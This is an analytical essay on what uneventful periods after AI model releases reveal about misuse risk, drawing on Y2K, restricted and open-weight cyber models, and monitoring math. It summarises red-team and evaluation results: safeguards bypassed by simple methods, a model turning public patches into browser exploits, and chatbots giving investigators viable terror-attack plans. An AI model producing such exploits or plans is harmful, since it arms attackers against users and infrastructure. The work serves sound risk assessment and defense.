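Laboratory trials are much slower than AI development. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session, and by then developers had already replaced the models tested.

Righetti proposes running a large trial roughly every six months. Developers would keep using quick tests on each new model, and the trials would show how well those tests predict what people can actually do with the models. The proposal, as METR published it, assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards if a trial turns out badly. Developers can't do this after releasing a model's weights, so trials of open-weight models would have to come before release.

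Some developers now run their own small trials before release. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares novices using an early version of Beam with novices using Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Both groups wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Experts scored the plans, but nobody tested them in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

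Comparing a new model with one that attackers can already get is a sensible way to estimate marginal risk, but the baseline rises with every release. Suppose each of ten successive models makes people 10 percent more likely to succeed than the model before it. Every developer could truthfully report a small difference, probably too small for a trial of this size to detect. By the tenth model, people would be 2.6 times as likely to succeed as at the start. A trial that also includes a group with only the internet, as Active Site's did, would reveal the accumulated change.

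## Quiet produced by precautions

The novices in Active Site's trial used AI models with the safety filters turned off, while the public could use those models only with the filters on. If nobody has made a biological weapon with the models' help, the models may have been little use for it, or the filters may have worked. Developers could relax the filters if the danger is small, because the filters would then mostly inconvenience honest users, but relaxing them would be a serious mistake if they are preventing attacks.

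| | Precautions taken | No precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Danger real | Quiet, if the precautions work | Harm |
| Danger small | Quiet | Quiet |

When people take precautions, quiet is likely whether or not the danger is real. Only cases without precautions can distinguish successful prevention from a false alarm, because a real danger should cause harm in those cases.

Suppose a real danger would cause an average of three incidents a year without precautions. The chance of a quiet year would be exp(−3), or 5 percent. Precautions that stop nine incidents in ten would raise it to exp(−0.3), or 74 percent. Suppose someone starts with equal odds on a negligible danger, a real danger with working precautions, and a real danger with useless ones. After a quiet year, the probabilities become 56, 41 and 3 percent. The quiet year nearly rules out a real danger with useless precautions, but it is weak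 evidence about which of the other two is true.

### The year 2000 problem

The best-known dispute of this kind is about the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. People feared that banks, power grids and air traffic control would fail at midnight on December 31, 1999. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong.

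Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, argues that the repairs worked. Programmers rewrote dates with four digits, replaced old systems, or added rules for guessing the century. Thomas's best evidence comes from tests on systems that nobody had repaired yet. When a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to January 1, 2000, the reactor shut down. When Chrysler did the same at an assembly plant, the security system would not let anyone in or out. These tests show what would have happened without repairs, which the quiet on the day could not show. But Thomas had led Deloitte's Y2K consulting business and naturally chose striking examples. Most equipment was fine; the food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and only about three of those had a problem.

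In *The Y2K scare* (2004), the economist John Quiggin argues that most of the money spent on Y2K preparations was wasted, as he had also said in newspapers before the date. He thought organizations should have repaired a few critical systems and otherwise waited to see what broke. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, Eastern Europe did almost nothing, and many small American businesses were unprepared, yet none of them had serious trouble. In surveys taken before the date, more than 70 percent of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, but the public had noticed hardly any.

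Quiggin also treats 1999 as an early test. Gartner, a consultancy, had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur that year, as computers began handling dates in 2000. Nobody reported a critical system failing, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. That estimate is too confident because, by the rule of three, a count of zero in 1999 was compatible with an expected number as high as three, which implies up to about six in 2000. Many organizations had also finished their repairs by then, so 1999 was only partly a test of unrepaired systems.

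### How sound the comparison is

Italy is a poor example of a country that took no precautions against Y2K. In 1999 it spent about $97 on Y2K per telephone line, against $195 in the United States. The number of lines is a rough measure of how computerized a country was. Italy probably did far less overall, because American work had started much earlier and cost an estimated $100 billion in total, or about $580 a line. But by Quiggin's own account, Italy concentrated on critical systems, which Quiggin would also have repaired, so its experience is evidence about skipping the other repairs.

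Bulgaria is a better example. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations, calculated that spending in 1999, adjusted for the number of automated systems, ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. It acknowledged that late starters had apparently done no worse, and attributed this to their access to other countries' knowledge and much cheaper tools. Repairing a line of code cost $1 to $2 in 1996 and eventually cost a few pennies. Cheaper tools probably don't account for the whole spending gap, because by 1999 Sweden could buy them too.

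Countries that did little also benefited from repairs made elsewhere. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out that software companies distributed their patches worldwide, which protected people who had not prepared, just as an unvaccinated child may escape measles because the other children are vaccinated. Quiggin replies that if Italy could rely on American work, Australia should have done the same. That may have been good advice for Australia, but it would not have worked for everyone, because somebody had to write the patches.

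The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) judged the American effort justified but called the quiet abroad "somewhat surprising". The committee suggested that multinational companies had helped prepare their host countries, that other countries had done more work in the last two months than outsiders realized, and that switching to manual operation had worked well. It also reported evidence that one of the main fears, the failure of chips built into other equipment, had been greatly exaggerated. Forecasters had expected 2 to 3 percent of these chips to fail, but testing in late 1999 put the figure at 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower. Repairs can't explain that difference, because the lower figure came from examining the chips.

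Some unrepaired systems did fail. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* describes a hospital in Sheffield, England, that had not protected its software. About 150 pregnant women received incorrect results, and four women whose risk the hospital had understated gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome. Nobody noticed the error for four months. Waiting for a system to break is reasonable only if someone will notice quickly and can repair the damage.

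The comparison between countries is therefore fairly good evidence that organizations overspent on minor systems, but weak evidence that critical systems needed no repair, since almost every highly computerized country repaired them. Thomas concedes that suppliers, consultants and headline writers exaggerated the threat, and Quiggin concedes that the repairs prevented some problems.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

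On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar.

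Six weeks later, Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) reported that the early fears were looking exaggerated. The absence of a disaster in those weeks was almost no evidence about the model, because attackers didn't have it and couldn't have used it however dangerous it was. In TechCentral's version of the story, some security practitioners made the better argument that even access to such a model would not immediately enable hacking operations. Like Saxe's argument about attackers' other needs, this doesn't depend on the quiet.

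Attackers could, however, use a model that was nearly as good. As Schneier (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, anyone could already use GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it completed a simulated corporate cyberattack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The gap was wider when AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at one simulation, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and was the first model to complete another. Because GPT-5.5 was generally available, the weeks after its launch were a better test of the fears than the weeks after Anthropic's announcement. But GPT-5.5 was hosted, with its own safeguards, and a few weeks is short compared with most adoption lags.

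Glasswing combined withholding the model with repairing software, but only the repairs keep working after attackers get a similar model. By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, whose maintainers had patched only 75, or 14 percent. Anthropic thought its count missed some patches and expected many more to follow. Some partners were faster, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. But most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were apparently still unpatched, so patching can't have been the main protection there. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

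Researchers could later compare attacks on the early partners' software with attacks on other software, using organizations without early access as a comparison group. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, noted that the program seemed to leave out companies such as Siemens and Rockwell, whose products control power grids and factories. Anthropic added about 150 organizations in June, including some in power and water. The comparison would have the same problem as with Y2K, because a patch to shared open-source code also protects organizations outside the program. The groups also differ in other ways. In one survey that IAPS cites, only 15 percent of organizations running industrial systems applied patches at least monthly.

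Anthropic later released Fable 5 to the public. It has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but more guardrails. Anthropic suspended both models in mid-June because of US export controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned about two weeks later, and any quiet since then is evidence about the model with its guardrails.

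The two models are a poor natural experiment. Mythos 5 operates without some of the standard restrictions, ForkLog reports, but Anthropic selects the organizations that can use it, so a lack of misuse by them is little evidence of what criminals would do with the same access. *The Drill* (aninformedcitizen) agrees that the early fears were overdone but points out that the caution was one company's choice, which another developer might not repeat.

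### Biological safeguards and the 2024 elections

In 2025 developers began adding stronger safeguards against biological misuse to their hosted models, Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 in May and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent in July. Both described this as a precaution. The safeguards include classifiers, programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones.

We can't tell from the absence of attacks since then whether the safeguards worked. If there would have been one attack a decade without them, the chance of a year with no attack was 90 percent. Safeguards that stop nine attacks in ten would raise it only to 99 percent. Active Site's trial is more informative. Novices with unfiltered models were no more likely to finish the tasks than novices with only the internet, which suggests that filters were not the main thing stopping novices in mid-2025. The trial can't show whether filters have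 prevented attacks by experts, or by novices using later models.

Companies and officials also prepared for the 2024 elections. The United States banned AI voices in robocalls, and twenty technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI election content in February of that year. AI companies' refusals to make images of candidates probably do little to explain why there were so few political deepfakes. Anyone refused by a chatbot could use an open-weight image generator, which has no operator to refuse requests. If the refusals had been preventing a large number of deepfakes, people should have made many of them with those generators instead. Fines and bad publicity are a more plausible cause, because they can deter people whichever tool they use.

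### Telling prevention from a false alarm

Skeptics can fairly object that anyone whose warning doesn't come true can say the precautions worked. Quiggin explains why officials had an incentive to say this about Y2K. An official who recommended repairing everything could credit the repairs if nothing happened, while one who recommended waiting would be blamed for any failure. Some defenders of the repairs also predicted more trouble during 2000, and one listed sixteen critical dates. Little happened, and within months governments closed programs they had planned to run for years. An AI company has a similar incentive when it announces both a dangerous model and a plan to contain it, since a quiet year makes the plan look successful.

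Defenders of a precaution need to say in advance what they would expect to see if it was working, so that their claim can be tested. They might expect a record of blocked attempts. A developer that stops 200 people who each had a 1 percent chance of carrying out an attack has prevented about two attacks, but none if the 200 were curious students. The count of refusals is the same in both cases, so the developer also has to investigate who was asking and what the model would have given them. If good monitoring finds almost no serious attempts, the safeguards have probably prevented little, unless they discouraged people from trying.

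An unprotected comparison group can reveal that kind of deterrence. Suppose attackers are equally likely to target two groups of companies, and only one group has a safeguard. If five independent attacks succeed, all against the unprotected group, the safeguard probably helped, because a useless safeguard would produce that result only 1 time in 32. If both groups stay quiet for long enough, the danger was probably smaller than the warnings implied. But if the safeguard also protects the group without it, as Y2K patches did, both groups can stay quiet even when the danger is real.

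A rise in harm after a safeguard is removed can also be evidence that the safeguard was working. The evidence is weaker if detection gets worse at the same time, as when Meta and X dropped professional fact-checking. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded a program that gives qualifying security professionals its most capable models with fewer blocks. If these users didn't misuse the models, that would mainly show that Anthropic had chosen them well. Removing the blocks for everyone would be more informative, but it would put people at risk who never agreed to the test. Trials of unfiltered models on harmless tasks avoid that risk and can measure part of what the filters prevent.

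## Growing capability and the open-weight cyber models of 2026

Even if a long quiet period proved that one model was harmless, developers would soon release stronger ones. Evidence from a quiet period becomes less reliable as models improve because people gathered it on less capable ones. Transfer is how far evidence about one model's safety carries over to a more capable one. It became a practical question in 2026, when models that anyone could download came close to the hacking skill that had led Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview.

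### A rule for transfer

Suppose an analyst expected a model to lead to 1.0 serious incident a year and lowered the estimate to 0.2 after a quiet period. Then a new model comes out. Let q be the probability that the new model behaves like the old one in whatever respect kept the period quiet. If it does, the lower estimate applies. If it doesn't, the quiet period is irrelevant and the analyst has to go back to the original estimate. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives

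new estimate = q × updated rate + (1 − q) × original rate

With q = 0.5, this is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0, or 0.6 incidents a year. The quiet period had lowered the estimate by 0.8, and half of that reduction carries over to the new model.

The right value of q depends on why the period was quiet. If demand was weak, as with political deepfakes, q should be close to 1. If the old model made too many mistakes to be useful, as GPT-2 did, q should be low, because developers are working to remove those mistakes. The same new model can have a high q for email fraud and a low one for breaking into networks.

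Small doubts about each new model add up over several generations. Suppose q is 0.8 for each new model, and once a model departs from the old pattern, later ones never return to it. The chance that the third new model still behaves like the one people observed is 0.8^3, or about 0.51. The risk estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.36 after one new generation, 0.59 after three and 0.74 after five, so an analyst who still quotes 0.2 after five generations understates the risk by a factor of almost four.

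The rule may also be too optimistic, because the original estimate was for the old model. If the new model could do things nobody feared from the old one, the rate in the second term should be higher. At three incidents a year instead of one, the new estimate would be 1.6, which is more than the analyst expected before the quiet period began. Better defenses could lower the estimate.

A quiet period with the new model can restore some of the lost confidence. If the true rate is either 0.2 or 1.0, the chance of a quiet year is 0.82 in the first case and 0.37 in the second. One quiet year therefore raises q from 0.5 to 0.69 and lowers the estimated rate from 0.6 to 0.45. But this works only if the new model is available long enough for misuse to surface before a stronger one replaces it.

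### How quickly open-weight models catch up

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and V4-Pro from its rival DeepSeek, and looked for hosted models that had performed about as well.

One set of tests had 70 short tasks. The easiest suited someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, and the hardest required about ten years' experience. The other tests simulated attacks on whole networks. In The Last Ones, the test AISI describes most fully, a model has to complete 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them.

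| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable hosted model | Gap in release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

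AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The gap has therefore probably narrowed, though less clearly for long attacks than for short tasks. AISI gives the simulations less weight because it has fewer of them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to Opus 4.6's.

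The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, an attacker with a weaker model can afford many more failed attempts.

A lead of four to seven months is short compared with most adoption lags. If misuse of a hosted model takes 18 months on average to surface, an open-weight model with similar skills will typically have been available for about a year by then. People therefore have to decide about the open-weight model before they have finished observing the hosted one. Even if the two models had identical skills, a quiet period after the hosted model's release would be a poor guide to the open-weight model's risk, because the hosted model has monitoring and safeguards that the open-weight model lacks.

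In June, Uren (2026) drew a stronger conclusion in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had just called for urgent action, which Uren took to mean that they no longer believed anyone could reserve these capabilities for well-meaning users. "Moot" goes too far, because a delay of a few months still gives defenders time to repair software. But Uren is right that restricting one company's model can't be a permanent solution.

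### Kimi K3 and the limits of official tests

The next strong open-weight model was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The British and American institutes tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* in July 2026. They found the model better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
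|---|---|---|---|
| Score on building attacks from 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24% | 32% | Not given |
| Flaws for which the model achieved the most serious outcome | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the top two |

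The zero in this table calls for the same caution as a quiet year, because by the rule of three, no successes in 41 attempts is compatible with a success rate as high as 7 percent. The single complete network attack may matter more. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. That figure overstates the risk to a real company, because the simulated network had no defenders or alarms, and a failed attempt on a real one might alert someone.

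Critics think tests like these understate what open-weight models can do. AISI wrote in July that its setup probably underestimated them slightly, because it had not tried to get the best possible performance out of each one. Some people who use the models for security work think the error is larger. They argue that a model that writes at great length may reach the limit on how much text it can process before it has shown all it can do. This complaint is reasonable, although the hosted models also do better when they can process more text.

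The comparison also makes the gap between hosted and open-weight models look larger than it is for an ordinary criminal. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, an option ordinary users don't have, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. If an analyst relies on scores that are too low, a model may already be outside the range covered by earlier evidence without the analyst realizing it, and the analyst will set q too high.

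### GLM-5.3 and a quiet month

The two institutes last updated their assessment of Kimi K3 on August 12. Two days later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards.

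AISI cautioned in July that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent leap by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By some measures, GLM-5.3 repeated it within weeks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported on September 29 that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits (working programs that take advantage of a flaw) without human help, as Mythos Preview could. In their test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Simple methods defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

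Fasano and colleagues wrote this for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if people distrust open-weight models. But government testers also found a large advance. CAISI had rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

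GLM-5.3 was less impressive on a broader measure, Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it first among open-weight models on that index, but level with the best hosted models of six or seven months earlier. Counting back from August, those hosted models would date from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore have matched Mythos Preview at building exploits without matching it at everything an attacker needs.

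On October 6 Nathan Lambert published *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made people fear Mythos, yet more than a month after its weights were released, there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert concluded that an accidental release of Mythos's weights in April would have left the world "more or less fine". Lambert expected that it would have caused more security incidents, but by accelerating existing trends rather than suddenly increasing risk. Lambert wrote that people who warned that open-weight models would cripple computer infrastructure had made a falsifiable prediction and were "set up to be wrong".

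The quiet after GLM-5.3's release was a better test than the uneventful launch of GPT-5.5. Z.ai could not monitor private copies of GLM-5.3, so its precautions are a much weaker explanation for the quiet. Lambert also chose a specific model and a specific fear instead of arguing from AI releases in general.

### How much that month was worth

If Z.ai kept to its schedule, it released the weights around August 28, which was 39 days before Lambert's post. By the rule of three, 39 quiet days rule out only rates above about 28 serious attacks a year, even if every attack becomes public immediately. The table uses the formula for adoption lags to give the probability of such a quiet period if GLM-5.3 led to 12 or 50 serious attacks a year that investigators eventually traced to it.

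| Average lag before an attack becomes public | Chance of 39 quiet days at 12 attacks a year | Chance at 50 attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.005 |
| Three months | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 18 months | 0.96 | 0.83 |

If attacks came to light immediately, the quiet would nearly refute a forecast of 50 attacks a year. If they took three months to come to light, someone who had thought 12 and 50 equally likely should lower the probability of 50 to about 32 percent. If they took 18 months, the probability should fall only to about 46 percent. Lambert could have some confidence that no immediate catastrophe had followed the release, but not much about the following year.

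The table also leaves out attacks that nobody would trace to GLM-5.3. Blanco, who largely repeats Lambert's case, is careful to say only that no serious attacks have been publicly attributed to the model. An overall rise in attacks would be easier to see but harder to attribute to one model.

Lambert's claim about April depends on inferring backward, from a model released in August to one that might have leaked months earlier. When GLM-5.3's weights came out, selected organizations had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months to find and fix flaws. A leak in April would have given attackers the same skills before that work began. The difference may have been modest, since maintainers were slow to patch many of the flaws, but a quiet September is still weaker evidence about the risk in April than about the risk in September.

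The warnings were also hard to score. Lambert later collected several from April. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had written that it would give attackers previously unknown flaws in essentially all software, and predicted chaos. Anthropic had written only that the consequences "could be severe". None of these quotations includes a number of attacks or a date by which to expect them. Anthropic had also predicted that such capabilities would soon spread to other developers, and they did in less than five months.

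### The disclosures of October 2026

Two weeks after Lambert's post, so many serious software flaws became public at once that people began calling the month "Black October". The most important were two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. The two, known together as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take control of a server without logging in. The PHP team released emergency fixes on October 21.

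*Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists other flaws from about the same week. They affected the code-hosting platform GitLab, the cloud platform Railway, and musl, a basic library that many Linux programs depend on. Someone also revealed several Linux flaws by posting them in the wrong group chat.

AI clearly helped find the PHP flaws, but the model credited was a hosted one. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, attributes the discovery to an OpenAI model. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's statement that advanced AI found the problem before attackers did. If so, the discovery was a success for defenders, though an alarming one, because the flaws had been there for years.

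Many websites went offline that day. Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) explains that operators shut them down as a precaution while they prepared to install the fixes. The outages could look like the disaster people had predicted, but they are not evidence that anyone had hacked the sites. A count of successful attacks would leave out the harm from these outages and the extra work for security teams. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that the people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain.

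On October 28, a week after the fixes came out, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries. They had compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network connected to the US government. Some attackers can evidently turn a newly published flaw into a breach within days, because they already have targets and a working operation. The slow spread of AI among ordinary fraudsters would be a bad guide to how quickly these groups move.

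The breach was serious, but it doesn't prove that open-weight models caused a major attack, because skilled state-linked groups were exploiting newly published flaws long before these models existed. OpenAI's model would presumably have found the PHP flaws even if Z.ai had never released GLM-5.3, so PHP2Shell was about equally likely whether or not GLM-5.3 was dangerous. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and PHP2Shell should barely change the estimate of harm from GLM-5.3.

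October is much stronger evidence for a different claim, that widely used software contains many serious flaws and that AI can now find them quickly. Lambert points to a steep rise in the number of flaws researchers report. This doesn't mean software has become less safe, because defenders can repair only the flaws they know about. But attackers can also learn from each repair, and an experiment by Epoch AI shows how much an open-weight model can do with that information.

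### Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3

When developers of open-source software fix a flaw, the corrected code is often public before users receive it in an update. This interval is called the patch gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use this gap to attack two web browsers, giving it only information that was public when each version came out.

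For each of the six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, GLM-5.3 produced a web page that could steal a file from a visitor's computer, even if the visitor clicked on nothing. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12. Computing cost about $1,000 per version. None of the companies providing access to the model blocked the work, which Ament and colleagues had described as a security exercise.

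The six successes in six attempts were not independent, which makes them less conclusive. The attacks on the most recent versions all relied on a second flaw that nobody had published. Ament and colleagues reported it to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27. The fix should make later attacks of this kind harder. The discovery also shows that GLM-5.3 could do more than study other people's repairs, since it had to find a way past the browser's remaining protections.

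Similar attempts against Google Chrome failed after the team spent around $100,000 on computing. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. The low cost per Firefox version excludes early experiments and the work of building a realistic test environment, which brought the total for the Firefox research to more than $100,000. An attacker starting from nothing would also have to pay some of those costs, but could then attack each new version cheaply.

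In Goldstein and Sastry's terms, this is evidence of plausibility and performance, not of observed use. It should still lead anyone who lowered their estimate of the danger because September was quiet to raise it again. It also gives a reason to expect quiet even if criminals are using the same method, since a victim would see an ordinary web page and might never learn how their password leaked.

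Stealing files from a test computer is also only part of a crime. As Lambert observed, the attacker still has to get people to visit the page and then profit from what is stolen. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) had argued in July that defenders have the advantage because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it. Epoch AI's result suggests a limit to that advantage, because finding a flaw first doesn't protect users until they have installed the fix, and both browsers already send out updates every week.

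### Lambert's partial revision

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* on October 25, Lambert (2026) and Florian Brand discussed whether they had been wrong about open-weight models. In the October 30 essay, Lambert largely stood by the original argument but admitted being nervous about it and not being an expert on cybersecurity.

The main change concerned the word "fine". Lambert wrote that the original post should have defined it, and now doubted that it was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. Lambert also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted a new era of instability but not a catastrophe. Lambert still expected the industry to have to work much harder to keep its customers safe, which is very different from having failures that shut down public infrastructure.

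That is a reasonable position given the evidence available at the end of October. The strain on responders could mean, as Lambert suggested, that the system was working. It could equally be an early sign that defenders were running out of capacity, and a report of strain in a single month isn't enough to tell which. Lambert also mentioned a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, reported the day before, but rightly treated it as weak evidence. Cryptocurrency companies had suffered large thefts for many years before these models existed.

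The original post was as vague as the warnings it criticized. Neither "fine" nor "disaster" came with a number or a date, so both sides could look at October and feel vindicated. Anyone who had predicted a rush of newly discovered flaws was right, while a prediction that an open-weight model would bring down hospitals or power grids within two months would have been wrong. But few of the people Lambert quoted had said anything so specific.

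By then, Moonshot was already planning to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. Ament and colleagues noted that early benchmark results suggested it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. Only about ten weeks would separate the two releases, which is too short for most misuse to surface, so the quiet after GLM-5.3 could justify only a small reduction in the estimated risk. With q at 0.5, half of that reduction would carry over to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

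## Combining the factors and planning what to watch

Before a model comes out, an analyst can calculate how much a quiet year would be worth by putting the rate of misuse, the detection probability and the adoption lag into one formula. The number of visible incidents to expect in T years is

λ × d × [T − m(1 − exp(−T/m))]

Here λ is the number of harmful projects people would start each year if the model were dangerous, d is the detection probability, and m is the average lag in years. As before, the chance of seeing none is e raised to the power of minus the expected number.

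The other factors affect the conclusion mostly by changing λ. Cheap substitutes, weak demand and effective precautions lower it, and a model that crosses a capability threshold raises it, perhaps steeply. The transfer probability q determines how much of the conclusion carries over to the next model.

### One quiet year for three harms

The table applies the formula to three harms, using illustrative inputs. The last column is for someone who initially thought the stated rate and a rate of zero were equally likely.

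| Harm | Projects a year (λ) | Detection (d) | Average lag in years (m) | Visible cases to expect | Chance of silence | Belief in the danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam campaigns | 50 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| Consequential election fakes | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.32 | 24% |
| Mass-casualty biological attack | 0.02 | 1 | 2 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 49.9% |

For spam, detection matters most. Fifty campaigns a year would give investigators many chances to find one, but it's hard to tell from an email whether an AI wrote it. If the share of AI campaigns they recognize falls from one in five to one in a hundred, the chance of silence rises from 0.003 to 0.75. If they still recognize one in five but the average lag grows from six months to two years, the chance rises only to 0.12.

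For election fakes, the result depends mainly on the requirement that a fake be "consequential". Investigators have to show both that a recording was fake and that it changed something, and after the Slovak election nobody could show both. If they can do so for only one consequential fake in twenty, the chance of silence is 0.89. The formula also assumes that the four fakes are spread evenly over the year, so it overstates what anyone can learn from a year without a major election.

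For a biological attack, only the rate matters much. Detection is already perfect in this example, and removing the lag lowers the chance of a quiet year only to 0.98. Even at ten times the rate, or one attack every five years, the chance would be 0.96 with the lag included. Better monitoring of completed attacks can't make a single quiet year informative about a harm this rare.

These results assume that the inputs are known, but they usually aren't. Suppose each of the three inputs for spam could be either half or twice the value in the table, with all eight combinations equally likely. The average chance of silence rises from 0.003 to about 0.075, so a quiet year leaves belief in the danger at 7 percent instead of 0.3 percent. About nine-tenths of that average comes from the two combinations in which campaigns are rare and hard to detect. Similar uncertainty about the biological inputs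 barely changes the result, because silence was almost certain anyway.

### Deciding in advance what silence would mean

A developer can plan its monitoring so that silence would be surprising if the model were dangerous. The plan has to start with the number of incidents expected by a given date. By the rule of three, the developer can reject a forecast if no cases have appeared by the time it implies about three visible ones. With the inputs in the table, reaching that point takes eight months for spam, two years for election fakes and about 152 years for a biological attack. A developer that works this out before a release will know that six months without an attack can't rule out the biological forecast, however carefully people watch.

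The developer can measure detection by planting test cases. Testers run harmless campaigns that resemble real misuse, without telling the watchers, and count how many the watchers find. If they find 4 out of 20, the best estimate of d is 0.2, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 44 percent. At the low end, 50 spam campaigns a year would still have about a 20 percent chance of producing a quiet year, so 20 test cases are too few for much confidence. Real attackers may also hide better than testers do, which would make the estimate too high.

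Testers already do something close to this. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that four leading chatbots produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked for them. That exercise tested the chatbots' safeguards. A similar one could also measure detection if the companies checked afterwards whether they had flagged the investigators' accounts. Open-weight models have no accounts to flag, but testers could give forensic investigators the traces of simulated attacks and see how many they link to the right model.

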